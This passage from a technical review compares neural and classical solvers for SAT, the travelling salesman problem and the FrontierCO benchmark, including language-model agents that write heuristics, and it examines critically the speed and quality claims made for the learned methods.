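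All of these gains are relative to a version of WalkSAT that ignores break counts and flips random variables. The network raised the ratio at which this search begins to fail from about 2.9 to 3.2, while ordinary WalkSAT with tuned noise still works above 4.2. Kramer and colleagues say that their solvers cannot compete with the best ones. In response to the benchmark, they add that they aim to improve a given local search and do not claim that networks beat classical solvers. It is still unknown whether the same estimates would improve tuned WalkSAT or FMS.

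Classical local search has also continued to improve. *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (Schwardt and Budich, 2025) reports that WalkSAT often gets stuck in assignments where many clauses have two or three true literals, whereas solutions of hard formulas tend to have fewer such clauses. The paper's solver, DOCSAT, adds a small penalty to the break count for flips that create more true literals. In tests on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas with up to 15,000 variables and 4.27 clauses per variable, a single run's chance of success fell by about 0.2% with each added variable for WalkSAT and by about 0.03% for DOCSAT. At 5,000 variables, these rates reduce WalkSAT's chance by a factor of about 22,000 and DOCSAT's by a factor of 4.5.

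## Learned edge heatmaps against Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun on the travelling salesman problem

LKH, the classical program to beat on the travelling salesman problem, is far more elaborate than WalkSAT or focused Metropolis search, which each fit in a few lines of code. On random problems with 1,000 cities, it finds tours within about 0.14% of the optimum in a fifth of a second. Many learned solvers for large tours use a neural network to score every edge, then pass these scores, called a heatmap, to a search that exchanges edges much as LKH does. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, replaced the networks with a one-parameter formula, which did better than most of the networks. In their tests, LKH-3 also found tours much closer to optimal than any heatmap-guided solver did with the same processor and search time.

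### 2-opt, 3-opt and chains of exchanges

The two-edge exchange described in the first section is called a 2-opt move. If the tour runs from a to b and later from c to d, the move replaces these two edges with a–c and b–d, and the length changes by

d(a,c) + d(b,d) − d(a,b) − d(c,d)

where d is the distance between two cities. The part of the tour between b and c now runs backwards, but its length stays the same.

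Cities A, B, C and D lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 high, clockwise from the top left. A fifth city, X, is one unit above the middle of the bottom side. The tour A–C–B–X–D crosses itself and has length 16.06. One 2-opt move replaces A–C and B–X with A–B and C–X, which gives the shortest tour, A–B–C–X–D, with length 14.47. Another 2-opt move on the original tour replaces A–C and X–D with A–X and C–D, which gives A–X–B–C–D, with length 15.66. This tour is 8% longer than the shortest because it connects X to the top corners instead of the closer bottom ones, but none of its five possible 2-opt moves shortens it.

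A k-opt move removes k edges and adds k others. Here a 3-opt move solves the problem by removing A–X, X–B and C–D and adding A–B, C–X and X–D. The number of possible k-opt moves grows as n^k for n cities, so a program cannot try them all. Lin and Kernighan's answer, from 1973, was to build a large move one exchange at a time. Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026), in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, describe how this works. The search removes an edge, adds a new edge from one of its ends, removes an edge at the city it has just reached, and so on. It continues only while the removed edges are longer in total than the added ones. The 3-opt move above is such a chain:

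| Step | Removed | Added | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–X (2.83) | X–C (2.24) | 0.59 |
| 2 | C–D (4.00) | D–X (2.24) | 2.36 |
| 3 | X–B (2.83) | B–A (4.00) | 1.18 |

The last edge returns to A, where the chain began, and the result is a valid tour. Closing the chain one step earlier by joining D to A would not work because the tour already contains that edge.

### How LKH chooses its edges

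LKH speeds up this search by allowing only a few candidate edges at each city. It ranks them with the help of 1-trees. To build a 1-tree, set one city aside, link all the others without forming a loop, and attach the remaining city by two edges. Every tour is also a 1-tree, so the shortest 1-tree is never longer than the shortest tour. *Bandit based Dynamic Candidate Edge Selection in Solving Traveling Salesman Problems* (2025) gives the ranking formula:

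α(i,j) = L(i,j) − L

Here L is the length of the shortest 1-tree, and L(i,j) is the length of the shortest 1-tree that contains the edge between i and j. An edge with a low α-value belongs to a short 1-tree and probably to a short tour. In the rectangle, with X set aside, the shortest 1-tree has length 14.47 and can be the shortest tour itself, so A–B has an α-value of 0. Any 1-tree that contains A–X is at least 0.59 longer, so A–X ranks below A–B even though it is much shorter. LKH also adds penalties to the cities, which bring the length of the shortest 1-tree closer to that of the shortest tour.

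LKH keeps the five edges with the lowest α-values at each city, according to *Machine Learning-based Two-Stage Graph Sparsification for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (Lin, Mei and Zhang, 2026). With 10,000 cities, this leaves roughly 50,000 to 60,000 of the 50 million possible edges.

The basic step in LKH is a chain of up to five exchanges, called a sequential 5-opt move. When no chain shortens the tour, LKH tries certain moves that no chain can produce. It then begins a new trial from another starting tour. More trials usually give better tours but take longer, so any comparison with LKH depends on how many trials it runs.

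### Neural tour builders on larger problems

The pointer network and its early successors build a tour one city at a time. One of the best known is the attention model, which Kool, van Hoof and Welling published in 2019 and trained by reinforcement learning on problems with up to 100 cities. Xia and colleagues list its results on larger problems alongside those of simple classical rules. Random insertion adds the cities in random order, each where it lengthens the tour least. Farthest insertion always adds the city farthest from the current tour. The table gives optimality gaps:

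| Method | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 20.99% | 34.75% | 97.39% |
| Random insertion | 12.21% | 12.98% | 14.04% |
| Farthest insertion | 10.57% | 11.25% | 12.29% |

At 10,000 cities, the attention model's tours are almost twice the optimal length, while the insertion rules do almost as well as on smaller problems. Joshi, Cappart and colleagues studied this loss of quality in 2022. Davidovitch and colleagues summarise their findings as follows: training from scratch on large problems takes a great many examples, but a network trained on small problems improves with further training on large ones.

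Part of the difficulty is that edge lengths change with the number of cities. Irazusta Garmendia (2026), in *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer*, points out that if n cities lie in a square of fixed size, the edges of a good tour shrink in proportion to 1/√n. They are about a third as long at 1,000 cities as at 100, so a network that reads raw distances receives values that were absent from its training data.

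The same study tested three networks that choose 2-opt or similar moves. All three had trained on 100 cities, where they beat a greedy search that always makes the best 2-opt move, but they did worse than that search from 500 cities upwards. Irazusta Garmendia's own network, NICO, receives the exact gain of every move and learns only when to depart from the greedy choice. Trained on at most 100 cities, it has a gap of 1.1% at 1,000, compared with 10.7% for greedy 2-opt and 36% for the best earlier network.

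Ba and colleagues surveyed neural routing solvers and tested them on problems unlike their training data. Many of the solvers did worse than random insertion or even the nearest-neighbour rule.

### Heatmaps and the search that uses them

In 2021 Fu, Qiu and Zha proposed a different division of labour for large problems. A neural network produces a heatmap of the edges, and a search called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses it to find a tour. The name comes from game-playing programs, but here the search works on complete tours and changes them by k-opt moves:

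1. Build a random starting tour that favours edges with high scores, and improve it with 2-opt.
2. Remove an edge and choose a new one at random, again favouring high scores. Continue the chain as in the Lin-Kernighan method.
3. If the resulting tour is shorter, keep it and raise the weights of the edges that the move added.
4. When the search finds no more improvements, start again from a new random tour.

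The score that guides these choices is

Z(i,j) = W(i,j) / (average weight of the edges at i) + c √( ln(M + 1) / (Q(i,j) + 1) )

where W(i,j) is the edge's weight, initially 100 times its value in the heatmap. M counts all choices so far and Q(i,j) counts how often the search has chosen this edge, so the second term favours edges it has rarely tried. The constant c sets the strength of this effect.

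Four well-known solvers differ mainly in how they produce the heatmap. Att-GCN, Fu and colleagues' network, learns from small solved problems, then scores overlapping parts of a large problem and combines the scores. DIFUSCO, the diffusion model that also solves independent-set problems, needs solved examples of each size. DIMES uses reinforcement learning, and UTSP trains without solved examples on a loss that rewards short, tour-like sets of edges. None of the four includes the search in its training, so a heatmap that scores well in training may still guide the search badly.

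### SoftDist and the all-equal heatmap

Xia and colleagues proposed a heatmap called SoftDist, which depends only on distances:

score(i,j) = e^(−d(i,j)/τ) / Σ e^(−d(i,k)/τ)

The sum runs over all other cities k, so the scores at each city add up to 1. The single parameter τ determines how strongly the formula prefers short edges. For 500 cities in a unit square, Xia and colleagues set it to 0.0066. At this value, an edge of length 0.04 gets about 5% of the score of an edge of length 0.02. They chose τ by running the full search with many values on separate problems. The networks' training does not include running the full search. The best values were 0.0051 for 1,000 cities and 0.0018 for 10,000, so τ shrinks roughly in proportion to the distances between neighbouring cities.

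They then ran the search with its default settings on the standard test problems:

| Heatmap | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO | 0.51% | 1.18% | 2.77% |
| SoftDist | 1.44% | 2.20% | 3.13% |
| Att-GCN | 1.64% | 2.37% | 3.80% |
| DIMES | 1.77% | 2.44% | 3.23% |
| UTSP | 3.41% | 4.40% | – |

SoftDist beats every network except DIFUSCO, which has the smallest gap at all three sizes. Xia and colleagues had to reproduce the DIFUSCO heatmaps and warned that the resulting gaps might be too high, but these gaps are close to those Sun and Yang originally reported. At 1,000 cities, however, DIFUSCO took almost 12 minutes to produce heatmaps for the test set, followed by just over 3 minutes of search, while SoftDist produced its heatmaps in a fraction of a second.

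A second experiment used the search settings from the UTSP paper and less than half the search time. One of its heatmaps gave every edge the same tiny value, so the search had to rely on the weights it learned from its own successful moves. With this heatmap, the gap was 1.06% at 500 cities, compared with 0.90% for DIFUSCO, 1.03% for SoftDist and 1.09% for UTSP. At 1,000 cities, it was 1.85%, slightly worse than most of the others but better than DIMES, at 2.11%. Under these settings, the networks reduced the gap by at most 0.3 percentage points.

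### The Score against LKH-3

LKH-3 and the heatmap-guided search both run on ordinary processors, which makes a direct comparison possible. Xia and colleagues ran them on the same 64-core processor with the same number of threads, and gave LKH-3 as much time as the search took. They defined

Score = (gap of LKH-3) / (gap of the heatmap-guided search)

so a Score of 100% means that the two are equally good. At 10,000 cities, SoftDist had a gap of 3.13%, and the published Scores imply that LKH-3 had a gap of about 0.94% in the same time. This gives 0.94/3.13, or about 30%.

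| Heatmap | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO | 2.39% | 7.78% | 33.82% |
| SoftDist | 0.84% | 4.17% | 29.88% |
| DIMES | 0.68% | 3.75% | 28.99% |
| Att-GCN | 0.74% | 3.87% | 24.66% |
| UTSP | 0.35% | 2.08% | – |

The comparison favours the networks because it excludes the time taken to produce the heatmaps. But the Score can exaggerate small differences. At 500 cities LKH-3 is almost perfect, so even DIFUSCO scores only 2.39%, although its tours are just half a per cent too long. The percentages at 10,000 cities are easier to interpret because LKH-3 still had room to improve there. Using UTSP's search settings raised the best Scores to 6% at 500 cities and 14% at 1,000, and changing the time limit did not put any heatmap ahead of LKH-3.

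### Min's comment

In *Comment on paper*, Yimeng Min (2024), who developed UTSP with two colleagues, argued that Xia and colleagues had measured time unequally when comparing SoftDist with the networks, and had not run every step on the same hardware. UTSP's time included saving and loading the heatmaps, while SoftDist's did not. Without this step, UTSP needs about one second to produce its heatmaps for the 1,000-city test set, not the 3.35 minutes that Xia and colleagues listed. Min also objected that they had tuned SoftDist's parameter but had not tuned any of the other methods.

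Min's main evidence comes from the experiment with UTSP's search settings. At 1,000 cities, UTSP had a gap of 1.65% and SoftDist 1.73%, with almost equal running times. Att-GCN and DIFUSCO also beat SoftDist in that experiment, which strengthens the objection, though Min does not mention it. The general claim that a simple formula outperforms complex networks is therefore too strong. It holds for most of the networks under the default settings, but not at 1,000 cities under UTSP's settings.

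The same experiment also shows that the choice of heatmap makes little difference. UTSP beats SoftDist by 0.08 percentage points and the all-equal heatmap by 0.2, but at 500 cities it loses to both. Min does not discuss the comparison with LKH-3, and the objections do not affect it, because the Score never included time for saving and loading heatmaps. LKH-3 had a gap of about 0.22% in the time that UTSP's search needed to reach 1.65%.

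### Tuning the search for each heatmap

*Beyond the Heatmap* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the objection about one-sided tuning by tuning the search separately for every heatmap and every problem size. The tuned settings included the constant c, the number of candidate edges and the largest number of edges in one move. Pan and colleagues also added a new heatmap that needs no neural network. In optimal tours, more than 94% of edges lead to one of a city's five nearest neighbours, and more than 99% to one of its ten nearest. The new heatmap gives each edge a value equal to how often neighbours of that rank appear in good tours. Pan and colleagues call it parameter-free, although they needed solved problems to measure the frequencies.

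The table brings the two studies together for 1,000 cities. The LKH-3 figures are the ones implied by the published Scores:

| Heatmap | Default settings | UTSP's settings | Tuned for each heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO | 1.18% | 1.56% | 0.53% |
| SoftDist | 2.20% | 1.73% | 0.80% |
| Neighbour frequencies | – | – | 0.85% |
| Att-GCN | 2.37% | 1.58% | 1.09% |
| DIMES | 2.44% | 2.11% | 1.11% |
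| All-equal | – | 1.85% | 1.16% |
| UTSP | 4.40% | 1.65% | 1.53% |
| LKH-3, same search time | 0.09% | 0.22% | – |

Changing the settings makes more difference than changing the heatmap. Once the search suits each heatmap, SoftDist is well ahead of UTSP again, and UTSP does worse than no heatmap at all. DIFUSCO remains the best at 500 and 1,000 cities, so its network does provide useful information. At 10,000 cities, however, the neighbour frequencies win, with a gap of 2.13% against 2.36%. (DIMES has a listed gap of 0.43% at 500 cities, but its average tour length implies about 0.66%, the same as the all-equal heatmap.)

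A good heatmap can perform badly with poor settings. In Pan and colleagues' tuning runs at 10,000 cities, the gap of DIMES ranged from 4.86% to 91.31%. The networks' performance also depends on the size of their training problems. DIFUSCO's gap at 10,000 cities rises from 2.36% to 5.27% if it was trained on 500-city problems, while the neighbour frequencies from 500-city problems work just as well at 10,000. On problems with clustered cities, DIFUSCO is better at 1,000 cities and the neighbour frequencies are better at 500 and 10,000.

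Pan and colleagues did not repeat the equal-time test against LKH-3, but their search times were almost the same as in the default runs of Xia and colleagues. Comparing their results with the earlier LKH-3 gaps gives Scores of roughly 17% for DIFUSCO at 1,000 cities and 44% for the neighbour frequencies at 10,000. These are only estimates because the processors differed. With tuning, the methods come considerably closer to LKH-3 but still do not match it.

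### GPU solvers against short LKH runs

Since 2025, several groups have reported solvers that match or beat LKH-3 when time is short. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generation as Search Operator for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion-Based Combinatorial Optimization*, present GenSCO, which repeatedly disturbs a tour and uses a generative network to rebuild it. They report that it is 141 times faster than LKH-3 on 100 cities, with a gap of 0.000%, and about 10 times faster on 500 cities, with a gap of 0.02%.

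Such ratios depend on how long LKH-3 runs. Davidovitch and colleagues tested it with only 1 or 32 trials, on a single processor core. Their own solver, ResizeCO, trains a diffusion model on small problems, continues with reinforcement learning at the larger size, and improves its tours with a Lin-Kernighan search that follows many chains in parallel on a GPU. Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, present TRM4CO, a small network that runs repeatedly on the same problem and finishes with 2-opt. The table gives the gap and the average time per problem, not counting training:

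| Solver | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3, 1 trial, one core | 0.118%, 0.07 s | 0.139%, 0.18 s | 0.085%, 21 s |
| LKH-3, 32 trials, one core | 0.026%, 0.17 s | 0.036%, 0.44 s | −0.023%, 29 s |
| ResizeCO, one sample, GPU | 0.329%, 0.02 s | 0.208%, 0.05 s | 2.05%, 2.1 s |
| TRM4CO, GPU | 0.11%, 2.1 s | 0.27%, 4.4 s | 1.45%, 364 s |

The negative gap means that LKH-3 found shorter tours than the long LKH-3 runs used as the reference. At 500 cities, TRM4CO's tours are about as good as those from a single LKH-3 trial, but TRM4CO takes 30 times as long. Zhang and Swoboda's own table doesn't show this because it lists LKH-3 only as the reference, at 1,980 seconds per problem for 10,000 cities. A single trial at that size takes about 21 seconds and finds tours less than 0.1% longer than the reference.

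These runs also cast some doubt on GenSCO's tenfold speedup at 500 cities. LKH-3 took 22 seconds to reach 0.026% across all 128 test problems. A solver ten times faster would need about 2 seconds, but even GenSCO's shortest run took 2.5 seconds on the GPU that Davidovitch and colleagues used. A faster GPU could explain part of the difference, but the original comparison probably gave LKH-3 more trials than it needed.

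The evidence for ResizeCO is stronger. With more samples at 1,000 cities, it beats the single LKH-3 trial in both tour length and total time. Its network clearly contributes, since leaving out the reinforcement learning raises the gap from 0.208% to 0.774%, while leaving out the new k-opt search raises it only to 0.282%. However, ResizeCO ran on a whole GPU and LKH-3 on one processor core. The test problems are independent, so LKH-3 could solve several at once. On four cores, LKH-3 would finish the 1,000-city set in about 6 seconds, as fast as ResizeCO with one sample, and with a smaller gap. At 10,000 cities, LKH-3 could solve the 16 test problems on 16 cores in about 21 seconds, while ResizeCO takes 34 seconds and leaves a gap 24 times as large.

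In *Leveraging Structural Constraints for Diffusion-based Neural TSP Solvers*, Basson and Preux (2026) make a similar claim for PCI, a diffusion-based solver that turns each of its network's predictions into a tour, improves the tour with 2-opt, adds noise and predicts again. They report that PCI, running on GPUs, matches the balance of time and quality that LKH-3 achieves on a desktop processor for random problems with 1,000 cities. The shortest LKH-3 setting they tested allowed up to 500 trials per problem, but a single trial is enough to beat PCI's best gap of 0.31%. Their test therefore probably understates LKH-3's performance at short running times.

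PCI does less well on TSPLIB, a standard collection that includes many real-world problems. On 76 TSPLIB problems with 100 to 10,000 cities, its tours were about 1% longer than those LKH-3 found in the same time, although it did better on one. Basson and Preux explain that real problems have more structure than random ones, and that LKH-3 exploits this structure but their network was not trained on it. The random problems in most of these studies therefore favour the networks, because they come from the same distribution as the training data.

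### Networks inside LKH

Learning can also help LKH instead of competing with it. In NeuroLKH, a neural network chooses the candidate edges once, before the search begins. *Cascaded Large-Scale TSP Solving with Unified Neural Guidance* (2025) describes the result as faster and better than a search with the traditional candidates. *Multi-armed Bandit and Backbone boost Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun Algorithm for the Traveling Salesman Problems* (2025) introduces MABB-LKH, which has no neural network and adjusts the candidates during the search according to how well they have worked. On 30 TSPLIB problems with 500 to 6,000 cities, it performed better overall than two versions of NeuroLKH, one trained on evenly spread cities and the other on a mixture of patterns.

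Lin and colleagues use learning for an even smaller task. They combine the edges with the lowest α-values and those from POPMUSIC, a method that improves small overlapping parts of a tour and keeps the edges it finds there. A classifier then removes the least promising edges, using features such as an edge's length relative to its neighbours and whether both methods selected it. On problems with 500 cities, the simplest classifier, logistic regression, made LKH 1.2 times faster than with the full combined set. Compared with the α-value candidates alone, it reduced LKH's running time from 1.62 to 1.40 seconds and the gap from 0.305% to 0.261%. At 200 cities it improved the tours slightly but saved no time.

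HyperNS is a more ambitious hybrid that uses a heatmap to direct a Lin-Kernighan search towards the uncertain parts of a tour. Lu, Ma and Tao (2025), in *Empowering Targeted Neighborhood Search via Hyper Tour for Large-Scale TSP*, report that it finds competitive tours about five times faster than LKH-3. Zhang and Swoboda list its gap as 0.35% at 1,000 cities and 0.93% at 10,000. The gap at 10,000 cities is the lowest in their table among solvers that use a network, but it is about eleven times the gap of a single LKH-3 trial.

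## Neural solvers and language-model agents on very large instances

Most of the comparisons so far used random problems from the same generators that produced the networks' training data. *FrontierCO*, a benchmark that Shengyu Feng, Weiwei Sun and three colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tests learned solvers on competition and real-world problems, including tours of up to 10 million cities. Classical solvers had the best average on 14 of its 16 test sets. On each of the other two, a program written by a language model did slightly better, and both programs combined well-known local-search methods. Other groups have made clearer gains by using language models to improve strong classical solvers directly.

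### Design of FrontierCO

The benchmark covers eight problems and compares 16 machine-learning solvers with a strong classical solver for each problem. The reference solver is KaMIS for independent set, LKH-3 for the travelling salesman problem, and HGS, a genetic algorithm combined with local search, for vehicle routing. Where no specialised program dominates, Feng and colleagues used the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX.

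Every problem has an easy and a hard test set. The easy sets contain once-difficult instances that the best classical solvers can now handle, often getting within 1% of the optimum in an hour. The hard sets contain open instances, many without a known optimum. Some are hard because of their size and others because of their structure.

Each solver had up to an hour per instance on one processor core, and the neural solvers also had an Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU. The score is a gap, defined as the difference between the solution's value and the best known value, divided by the larger of the two. A tour twice as long as the best known one therefore has a gap of 50%, not the usual 100%. A solver that runs out of memory or time before finding a valid solution gets 100%. As printed, the formula gives a positive gap even to a solution that beats the best known value. This could matter for dominating set,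 where the best known values come from two-hour Gurobi runs.

### Independent set

The abstract mentions independent-set graphs with up to 8 million nodes, but this figure is almost certainly a mistake. The easy graphs come from a well-known collection of clique problems. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to each other. It becomes an independent set in the graph's complement, which has edges exactly where the original has none. The largest graph in the collection has 4,000 nodes, and its complement has 3,997,732 edges. Counting every edge twice gives 7,995,464, exactly the number of nodes the paper lists. The smallest number it lists, 1,404, is twice the number of edges in the complement of a 378-node graph. The hard graphs have 1,150 to 4,000 nodes, so none of the independent-set tests is especially large.

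The table gives average gaps and times, with the three language-model agents at the bottom:

| Solver | Gap, easy | Gap, hard | Time, easy | Time, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KaMIS | 1.51% | 2.65% | 223 s | 274 s |
| RLNN | 6.29% | 6.31% | 532 s | 1,064 s |
| DiffUCO | 9.54% | 6.45% | 154 s | 19 s |
| SDDS | 11.85% | 5.24% | 223 s | 27 s |
| Self-Refine | 1.30% | 4.02% | 3,600 s | 3,600 s |
| ReEvo | 1.44% | 4.81% | 3,600 s | 3,600 s |
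| FunSearch | 1.87% | 4.97% | 3,600 s | 3,600 s |

All three neural solvers do worse than KaMIS on both sets. SDDS, the successor to DiffUCO that Wu and colleagues left out of their study, beats DiffUCO only on the hard graphs. Both diffusion models do better on the hard set than on the easy one, probably because they were trained on RB graphs with 800 to 1,200 nodes. Only the hard graphs belong to the same family.

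SDDS is also faster than KaMIS on the hard graphs, taking a tenth of the time, although it needs a GPU and finds sets about 3% smaller. The comparison does not include minimum-degree greedy or a short KaMIS run, so it does not show whether a classical method could do as well in the same 27 seconds.

### The travelling salesman problem

The easy set has 29 TSPLIB problems with 1,002 to 18,512 cities, and the hard set has 19 synthetic problems with 10,000 to 10 million. An asterisk marks averages that include at least one failure:

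| Solver | Gap, easy | Gap, hard |
|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.03% | 2.89% |
| SIL | 2.51% | 21.34% |
| DIFUSCO | 4.19% | 69.04%* |
| LEHD | 10.23% | 76.84%* |
| ReEvo | 5.65% | 37.77% |
| Self-Refine | 6.29% | 32.00% |
| FunSearch | 6.79% | 35.82% |

LEHD builds a tour one city at a time and then repeatedly rebuilds parts of it. Its reported gap on a standard set of random problems was 0.72%. On the largest problem here, it would have to run its network 10 million times to produce a single tour, and it returned nothing within the hour.

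DIFUSCO's average of 69% on the hard set, with a standard deviation of 45.57%, almost certainly means that it failed on 13 of the 19 problems and came within about 2% of the best known tour on the other six. It had trained on problems with 10,000 cities, the smallest size in the set. A similar calculation suggests that SIL, a network designed for up to 100,000 cities, failed on three problems and had a gap of about 7% on the rest, although the paper marks no failures for it.

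LKH-3 could probably do better than 2.89%. It took an average of 21 seconds on the hard problems, compared with 65 seconds on the easy ones, so it must have run with much quicker settings and left most of the hour unused.

The networks might still be useful when time is short. To test this, Feng and colleagues ran every solver in a fast mode on 11 of the TSPLIB problems. These three show how the results change with size:

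| Cities | LKH-3 | SIL | DIFUSCO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,002 | 0.70%, 0.2 s | 0.82%, 27 s | 4.25%, 3 s | 17.02%, 6 s |
| 4,461 | 0.76%, 1 s | 2.64%, 39 s | 3.50%, 34 s | 16.00%, 81 s |
| 18,512 | 1.22%, 5 s | 5.56%, 41 s | 30.67%, 266 s | 29.64%, 4,767 s |

LKH-3 was faster and found shorter tours on all 11 problems. SIL's running time hardly grows with the number of cities, a clear improvement on LEHD, but even at 18,512 cities it takes eight times as long as LKH-3. DIFUSCO is unpredictable in this mode, with a gap of 3.20% on a problem with 15,112 cities and 30.37% on one with 14,051.

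### All eight problems

The next table compares the reference solver with the best neural solver and the best language-model agent on each test set. Picking the best of several solvers after the test makes the neural solvers and the agents look slightly better than they are.

| Problem | Reference, easy / hard | Best neural, easy / hard | Best agent, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | 1.51% / 2.65% | 6.29% / 5.24% | 1.30% / 4.02% |
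| Dominating set | 0.00% / 0.63% | 66.21% / 100%* | 6.19% / 5.71% |
| Travelling salesman | 0.03% / 2.89% | 2.51% / 21.34% | 5.65% / 32.00% |
| Vehicle routing | 0.11% / 6.74% | 1.97% / 11.35% | 3.86% / 6.52% |
| Facility location | 0.00% / 0.01% | 3.22% / 55.35% | 7.31% / 7.41% |
| p-median | 0.53% / 0.32% | 42.91%* / 100%* | 2.84% / 70.64%* |
| Job-shop scheduling | 0.00% / 0.01% | 12.78% / 1.03% | 5.05% / 1.14% |
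| Steiner tree | 0.00% / 0.50% | 14.00% / 13.10% | 8.29% / 5.82% |

The reference solvers have an average gap of 0.3% on the easy sets and 1.7% on the hard ones across the eight problems. ReEvo, the best agent overall, averages 7.25% and 19.25%. The best agent beats the best neural solver on 11 of the 16 test sets, but not on either travelling salesman set.

In many of the worst neural results, the solver returned no valid solution. DiffUCO and SDDS ran out of memory on every hard dominating-set problem. The task is to choose as few nodes as possible so that every other node has a chosen neighbour, and the hard graphs have 1 to 4.3 million nodes. LEHD produced no valid solution for any of the hard vehicle-routing problems, which have 3,000 to 30,000 customers, and DeepACO failed on some of them. In the p-median problem, which asks for the best locations for a fixed number of facilities, all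 three neural solvers failed on every hard instance.

Memory is a problem because these networks store a long vector where a classical solver may need only a single number. Time may also be a problem. In the facility-location tests, all three networks guide the branching of an exact solver, and on the hard set they have the same gap, 55.35%, probably because the solver ran out of time before their choices could affect the result.

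### What the networks contribute

Feng and colleagues also removed the neural part of two solvers. On the easy tours, DIFUSCO with 2-opt has a gap of 4.19%, compared with 20.09% for 2-opt alone. In facility location, a network that guides the exact solver SCIP lowers its gap from 6.50% to 3.22%. The networks help in both cases, but LKH-3 and Gurobi reach gaps of almost zero without them. The 2-opt baseline looks weak, since the greedy version in Irazusta Garmendia's study had a gap about half as large on random problems with 1,000 cities.

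Another recent benchmark, *ML4CO-Bench-101* by Ma, Pan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), focuses on the network's contribution. It tests learned solvers on seven problems, including independent set, MaxCut, and the symmetric and asymmetric travelling salesman problems, with 24 training and 65 test datasets of various sizes. In the first round of experiments, the simplest greedy decoder directly turned each network's output into a solution, with no local search afterwards. A later round added stronger decoding and post-processing and compared the best learned solvers with traditional ones.

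*ML4CO-Bench-101* is based on the view that heuristic tricks should not make up for weak learning, so its first round ranks networks by what they have learned. This helps with designing networks, because local search can hide the differences between them, as it did when Li and colleagues added it to both S2V-DQN and greedy. In *FrontierCO*, by contrast, DIFUSCO keeps its 2-opt step, and DeepACO uses HGS to improve its routes. Someone choosing a program needs this kind of test, because the whole program has to find the solution. A network could therefore rank well in Ma and colleagues' first round and still do poorly in *FrontierCO*. Feng and colleagues also count *ML4CO-Bench-101* among the benchmarks that focus on synthetic problems, which would leave the shift to real-world problems mostly untested.

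### When distances are not Euclidean

In the tours above, cities are points on a plane and distances are measured in straight lines. Nearby cities are therefore usually good candidates for the next stop, which is why a formula like SoftDist works so well. The asymmetric travelling salesman problem lacks this geometry. The distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A, and a detour through C can be shorter than the direct route.

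Feng and colleagues collected such problems from crane operation, robot motion, transport and data compression. The easy set has 131 cities per problem and the hard set has 323 to 932:

| Solver | Gap, easy | Gap, hard |
|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.00% | 0.08% |
| RRNCO | 1.42% | 15.46% |
| FunSearch | 0.00% | 3.52% |
| Self-Refine | 0.50% | 10.94% |

RRNCO, a recent network designed for real-world routing with asymmetric distances, has a gap above 15% on problems with fewer than 1,000 cities. LKH-3's gap stays within 0.1%, but it takes about 12 minutes on the average hard problem. FunSearch matches LKH-3 on the easy set.

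In another experiment, Feng and colleagues used the Steiner tree problem, where the goal is to find the tree with the lowest total edge weight that connects a given set of nodes and may pass through others. They trained one graph neural network on Euclidean graphs and another on non-Euclidean graphs to predict which extra nodes the best tree uses. The first quickly became accurate, but the second did not improve. They concluded that such networks rely on local patterns and cannot capture global structure.

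The result fits that explanation but does not prove it. The non-Euclidean graphs are based on hypercubes, which extend the cube from the second section to more dimensions and are hard even for the reference solver. Many of their nodes are interchangeable or nearly so, which could also make the best tree hard to predict, just as the network of Li and colleagues gives equal scores to the corners of a square.

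### How the language-model agents worked

An agent in *FrontierCO* receives a plain-language description of the problem and a Python template for a function that returns better and better solutions. A language model fills in the template, an evaluation program runs the code on development instances, and the results go into the next prompt. After 64 rounds, the program that did best on the development instances is run on the test instances.

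The three agents differ in what they show the model. Self-Refine gives it the best program so far and that program's results. FunSearch keeps ten separate populations of programs and puts two earlier programs into each prompt. ReEvo asks the model to reflect on which attempts worked and which failed. Self-Refine used OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long since overtaken, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

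Three of the agents' programs beat their reference solvers, but only by about 0.2 percentage points at most, far less than the variation between instances. On the easy independent-set graphs, Self-Refine has a gap of 1.30%, against 1.51% for KaMIS, and ReEvo also slightly beats KaMIS. However, Self-Refine and ReEvo used the full hour, while KaMIS stopped after about four minutes on average. On the hard vehicle-routing problems, FunSearch has a gap of 6.52% and HGS has 6.74%. HGS also had the full hour, but a gap that large makes it a weak reference for routes of this size.

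The winning programs mostly combine known methods. Self-Refine's solver shrinks the graph with reductions and solves small kernels exactly. On larger kernels, it runs the local search of Andrade, Resende and Werneck and combines solutions from a pool. It closely resembles KaMIS, which uses the same local search. FunSearch's routing program repeatedly disturbs a solution and then improves it, using standard insertion and neighbourhood rules. Across all eight problems, the agents most often wrote simulated annealing and large neighbourhood search, which removes part of a solution and rebuilds it.

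Feng and colleagues could trace every algorithm they found to an existing one, although they still refer to "novel strategy discovery" in their conclusion. A new combination of known parts can be valuable, but these results are evidence that the models have a good knowledge of the literature on heuristics, not that they have gone beyond it.

The agents' results were also very uneven. On the hard dominating-set problems, Self-Refine has a gap of 5.71%, compared with 95.21% for FunSearch. On hard vehicle routing, FunSearch has a smaller gap than Self-Refine, whose gap is 27.50%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the models have learned many heuristics but cannot reliably identify which one will work.

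The small size of the development problems is a simpler explanation for some of the failures. The tour problems had 1,000 cities and the p-median problems had 500 candidate locations, with a limit of five minutes per run. The tests went up to 10 million cities and almost 500,000 locations. A program that is too slow or uses too much memory at that scale would have looked fine during development. Better feedback during development might therefore have helped as much as better judgement.

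### Improving a tour or cut solver with a language model

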